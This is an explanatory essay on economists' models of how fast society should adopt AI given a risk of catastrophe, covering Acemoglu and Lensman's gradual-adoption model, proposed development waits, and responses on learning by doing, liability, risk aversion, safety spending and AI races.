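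Amodei's proposed speed limit would have companies wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. He recommends 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. Such a wait limits use, like a sandbox that restricts only one sector, AI research. But use in that sector speeds up the technology itself, and Acemoglu and Lensman treat its growth rate as fixed.

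The waits are also too short to lower the risk much in the model. With the example's starting values, 14 days without a disaster lowers the probability of one from 20% to 19.97%, and 90 days lowers it to 19.8%. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day offer inadequate and thinks companies need to stop altogether. Such short waits can only be worthwhile if people use them to test the AI model and fix the problems they find.

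Amodei does see the problem that way, and objects to treating AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds of disaster. In the model, the odds are fixed and nothing anyone does makes the technology safer. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge this limitation and say that faster adoption could be best if regulation or something else can prevent misuse.

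## How have economists responded, and which assumptions are in dispute?

Tyler Cowen, of George Mason University, was also bothered by the fixed odds of disaster. He was one of the first economists to comment on the paper, writing on his blog, Marginal Revolution, in July 2023, the month it came out. He wanted economists to explain how the risk arises in a decentralised system instead of taking it as given, though he did not expect that from a first paper. He was glad that someone had begun to work the problem out, and read the paper as a list of the assumptions one might need to argue for slowing AI down. He gave three reasons for going faster. People may learn from early adoption, especially if it is selective. A rival country with worse values and safety procedures may be competing to develop AI. And a central regulator could make AI more dangerous, for instance by pushing development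 into open-source forms that are harder to monitor.

In Quartz, a business news site, Tim Fernholz presented the paper as tentative support for slowing deployment by taxing machine learning and limiting which sectors may use it. He wrote that Acemoglu and Lensman found taxes ineffective, which is too strong, since a separate tax for each sector works perfectly in their model. Fernholz also reported how advocates of AI safety respond to Cowen's point about rivals. They argue that if people will misuse AI for mass surveillance, the US should pass laws to prevent that rather than adopt the technology in order to be first.

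### If only use reveals the harm

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that evidence about a new technology's dangers accumulates over time even if nobody uses it, because people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. Their results depend heavily on this assumption. In their slower-growth example, nobody uses the technology for the first 18 years, and the probability of a disaster falls from 20% to 9% over that period. If people could discover harms only by using the technology, they would learn nothing during those years and the probability would still be 20%.

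Gans analyzes that opposite assumption, which he calls learning by doing, in a two-period model. AI brings a benefit b for each unit of adoption, and if it is harmful it also does damage d, which is larger than b. The planner initially believes that AI is harmful with probability μ. If it is, the chance of finding out by the end of the first period equals the rate of adoption, so the planner learns nothing if no one adopts AI and knows for certain whether it is harmful if everyone does.

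When adoption is reversible, the planner should adopt AI everywhere at once if

μ ≤ (1 + β)b/(d + βb)

where β is the weight on the second period. Without the chance to learn, the cutoff would be b/d.

Suppose the benefit is 10, the damage is 30 and both periods count equally. A planner who can't learn should adopt only if the chance of harm is below one in three, but one who learns from use should adopt at anything up to one in two. If the chance is 40%, adopting everywhere loses 2 on average in the first period. But the planner then knows whether AI is safe and has a 60% chance of gaining 10 in the second period. That adds 6 on average, for an overall expected gain of 4.

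If adoption can't be undone, the first period becomes a limited trial. In the same example, the best rate of adoption is 58% when the chance of harm is 30%, 46% when it is 35%, and zero when it is 40%. Learning slows down the optimist, who would otherwise have adopted AI everywhere, and speeds up the mild pessimist, who would otherwise not have adopted it at all. (Gans's January 2024 manuscript has algebraic slips in the formulas for both cases. The cutoff above and these percentages follow from the payoffs he sets out.)

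Testing AI in a good enough laboratory would still be better than trying it on everyone. In the reversible case with a 40% chance of harm, waiting one period for a laboratory that catches every harm is worth 6, compared with 4 for adopting at once. Waiting is better as long as the laboratory would catch more than three-quarters of harms. Gans's disagreement with Acemoglu and Lensman is therefore largely about how much testing can reveal.

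Gans thinks testing before deployment can reveal a lot about drugs, buildings and other physical products, but less about technologies that change how people behave. For example, generative AI may make students harder to assess and so demotivate them at first, but give them new ways to learn in the longer term. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a plain-language summary of his paper, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real deployment. This is a difficulty for Acemoglu and Lensman because their leading examples are disinformation and chatbots in schools.

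Acemoglu and Lensman concede in their concluding remarks that early adoption might help people learn about misuse in general or about safe use in a particular sector. This could justify experiments in a few sectors, although early adoption might also raise the risk. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so the two sides' practical advice differs less than their models do. But small experiments, like laboratory tests, can miss effects that appear only with wide adoption. A trial in ten schools, for example, can't show what would happen to exams and employers if every pupil in the country had a chatbot.

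### If firms know more than the regulator

In all these models, the regulator sees all the available evidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, instead study a company that learns privately about the technology it is developing. The regulator doesn't know what the company will learn, how quickly, or whether it will learn anything, so it looks for the rule with the best worst-case result.

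Under the best rule, the company pays a fixed fee to take part, then develops the technology without further charge until it reaches a hard limit. This leaves the company free to act on what it learns. If it becomes pessimistic enough to stop, the regulator would want it to stop too.

The limit guards against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism, where the company is just confident enough to continue but a regulator with the same belief would stop. This can easily happen when the potential harm is sudden and extreme, such as an engineered pandemic, because each month without harm is mildly reassuring. They show that without a limit, a tax that rises steadily with development can lead to unboundedly bad results for society.

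Acemoglu and Lensman's planner also becomes more confident as years pass without a disaster, and knows exactly how much more confident to be because the model fixes how quickly a disaster would become apparent. Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator doesn't know how quickly that would happen. If the regulator learns as well as the company, Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend moving the limit only when the regulator's own beliefs change, not on the company's assurances. They call the policy a regulatory sandbox, but it caps how far a company develops a technology, whereas Acemoglu and Lensman's version delays use in dangerous sectors. Koh and Sanguanmoo's policy is therefore closer to what people asked for in 2026.

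### Paying after the harm

Acemoglu and Lensman consider only policies that act before a disaster. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, argues that making firms liable afterwards often works better. In his model, two new technologies compete, either might be harmful, and scientists choose which to improve. Liability does at least as well as a tax on use, which does at least as well as a ban on use. A ban on research always does worse than a ban on use.

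The research ban does badly because firms go on using the harmful technology in its crude form. A ban on use prevents that but, unlike a tax, rules out the possibility that further research will make the technology valuable enough to outweigh its harm. Liability has a further advantage when one technology has proved harmful and nobody yet knows whether the other is. Firms then take the second technology's possible harm into account because they would have to pay for it.

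This ranking is less relevant to Acemoglu and Lensman's tax than it first seems, because Gans allows a tax only on a technology already known to be harmful, while they tax expected harm before there is any evidence. Gans shows that a tax on expected harm achieves the best outcome in his model, given a particular formula for research success, but he sets it aside because governments might find it practically or politically difficult.

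The two models also differ in how they treat damage. Gans assumes it is fixed at an amount larger than the technology's value after one improvement but smaller than its value after two. He says that greater damage would strengthen the case for bans. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage grows as the technology improves, so a technology that does more harm than good never becomes worth using. Gans's argument against bans is therefore weak in their main case.

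Liability also depends on firms being able to pay. Gans caps the payment at the surplus the technology produces. In Acemoglu and Lensman's main model, a firm stuck with the technology after a disaster already bears damages at least as large as its output, so it has no surplus to pay out. Liability could then deter the firm only if it had other assets or insurance.

Acemoglu and Lensman set later taxes aside partly because firms might not believe they would have to pay them. This objection applies less to liability, because victims want compensation whether or not a lawsuit changes anyone's choice of technology. Gans has the better case for moderate harms caused by firms that can pay, but acting beforehand still looks necessary for the lasting disasters in Acemoglu and Lensman's paper.

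### Counting lives as well as output

Acemoglu and Lensman measure everything in output and assume that an extra unit is as valuable to a rich society as to a poor one. They call this a simplification and point to *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), by the Stanford economist Jones, which shows how much can depend on this assumption. Jones's model is separate from theirs, and he cites their paper in one sentence, for the result that irreversible costs can justify delay.

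Jones supposes that AI raises growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society should keep using it until

value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk of extinction

The right side is 10, and the left side is about 6 in the United States, where a year of life is worth around $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000 per person. The left side rises as people get richer, because an extra year of life becomes more valuable to them than extra spending.

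In Jones's model, how long society should run the AI depends on risk aversion, which measures how quickly the benefit of additional consumption declines. At 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. Above 1, wellbeing has an upper limit. If the yearly risk of extinction is 1% and risk aversion is 1, society should run the AI for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If risk aversion is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, society should not start at all in either case. Jones says he made up these risk figures.

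He also treats AI as a single gamble, in which it either kills everyone at once or succeeds. These are the largest risks worth taking:

| Risk aversion | Growth of 10% | Infinite consumption | Growth of 10%, and life expectancy rises from 100 to 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Longer lives make a big difference because the gain, like the potential loss, is in human life. Acemoglu and Lensman leave them out, which may bias their results towards delay if AI turns out to be good at medicine. Jones, however, counts a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, though he notes that many people would think the risk of extinction worse.

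Without risk aversion, the left side of Jones's equation would stay at 1, and society would run the AI indefinitely at either level of risk. Acemoglu and Lensman's planner has no risk aversion but is still cautious, because the damage from a disaster can exceed everything the technology produces. It isn't obvious how adding risk aversion would change their result. Society would fear a disaster more, but if it expected to become much richer, it would also care less about a given loss in the far future, and much of the case for caution in their example depends on such losses.

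### Paying to reduce the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones drops the assumption that society cannot reduce the risk. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. He notes that the US gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when facing a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

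Jones's main example assumes a 1% risk of extinction, which would happen after ten years if at all. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy in this example is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which cuts the risk to 0.67%. Jones then ran ten million simulations with different values. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, typically because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. Neither the example nor the simulations count future generations.

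The weak point is the effectiveness of spending, for which Jones has only assumed values. Still, this goes some way towards what Cowen asked for, and it suggests an option that Acemoglu and Lensman's planner lacks. If money can make the technology safer, years of waiting are worth more when researchers use them for safety work. Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the revenue on safety research. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar view, that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies substantial investment in safety. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe.)

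Tom Houlden has extended Jones's earlier model to pauses. In August 2025 he reported an error in his code. In the corrected version, some pause is optimal for certain parameter values.

### Is the old technology safe?

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a sector that waits is perfectly safe. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) questions that assumption in growth models generally. If society already has a technology that could destroy it, halting progress leaves it exposed for longer. Faster progress may bring protective technologies sooner, and it makes people richer, which makes them more willing to pay for safety.

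The second effect can make risk rise and then fall as an economy grows. Aschenbrenner and Trammell call this pattern an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve in the study of inequality. In the first version of the paper, Aschenbrenner (2019) suggested that we may live in a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy ourselves but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. In the 2025 version, they conclude that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

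This is a fair challenge to the assumption that the old technology is safe, but it does not directly support adopting AI quickly. The 2024 version argues for "sector-neutral acceleration", meaning faster progress across the board, whereas Acemoglu and Lensman study a single technology that may itself be the source of danger. They also point out that neither Jones nor Aschenbrenner, in the versions they had read, considered how fast adoption should spread across sectors or learning about the risk over time.

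### Rival countries

Acemoglu and Lensman do not suggest future work on Cowen's worries about rival countries and counterproductive regulators. They come closest when they say that many misuses of AI depend on market structure and on other regulations, such as privacy rules. Gans leaves international coordination for later work.

In their model, rivalry between countries could favor either waiting or adopting sooner. If a rival adopted first, a cautious country could learn from the results without adopting the technology itself, which is a reason to wait. But it might also lose trade or military strength, and suffer cyberattacks and disinformation from the rival's systems regardless of its own policy.

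Currie's draft student thesis, *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (2026), models such races directly. Competing teams may invest less in safety than a social planner would. Trust between them helps, as does a large lead, because a team far enough ahead may be able to take the socially best level of care and still win. Currie also finds that if racing raises consumption, the teams eventually become rich enough to stop. These models are separate from Acemoglu and Lensman's, and a draft thesis is weak evidence, but it shows why a rule designed for one careful planner may not work for competing teams that distrust each other.

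### Where the numbers come from

Acemoglu and Lensman doubled the median of about 10% from a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a research group. The McKinsey growth forecast, by Chui and colleagues (2023), runs only to 2040, while in the model the faster growth lasts forever.

A later survey by Grace and colleagues (2024) covered more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI outlets. Jones reports that the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and that the averages were above 10%. These medians are steady, but individual estimates vary widely. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite a 2023 study of experts and forecasters in which the 75th percentile estimate of extreme AI risks was about 100 times the 25th.

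Equation (8) shows roughly how much this matters. The table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time while keeping the rest of the published example the same.

| Assumption | Full adoption, 2.6% growth | Full adoption, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Published example: 20% chance of disaster, 20-year average wait | Year 43 | Year 59 |
| 10% chance | Year 32 | Year 46 |
| 5% chance | Year 24 | Year 35 |
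| 20% chance, 50-year average wait | Year 51 | Year 90 |

Full adoption comes a decade or two earlier if the survey figures are not doubled, but adoption is still gradual and faster growth still delays its completion. The average wait before a disaster matters more for the fast-growing technology, and Acemoglu and Lensman give no source for their figure.

Jones's growth rate of 10% can't be used in this table, because the model only works when growth is below the 4% discount rate. He chose that rate to give AI the benefit of the doubt. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that there is "a huge amount of uncertainty" about the values in their own model and call for careful empirical work on the costs and benefits of generative AI.
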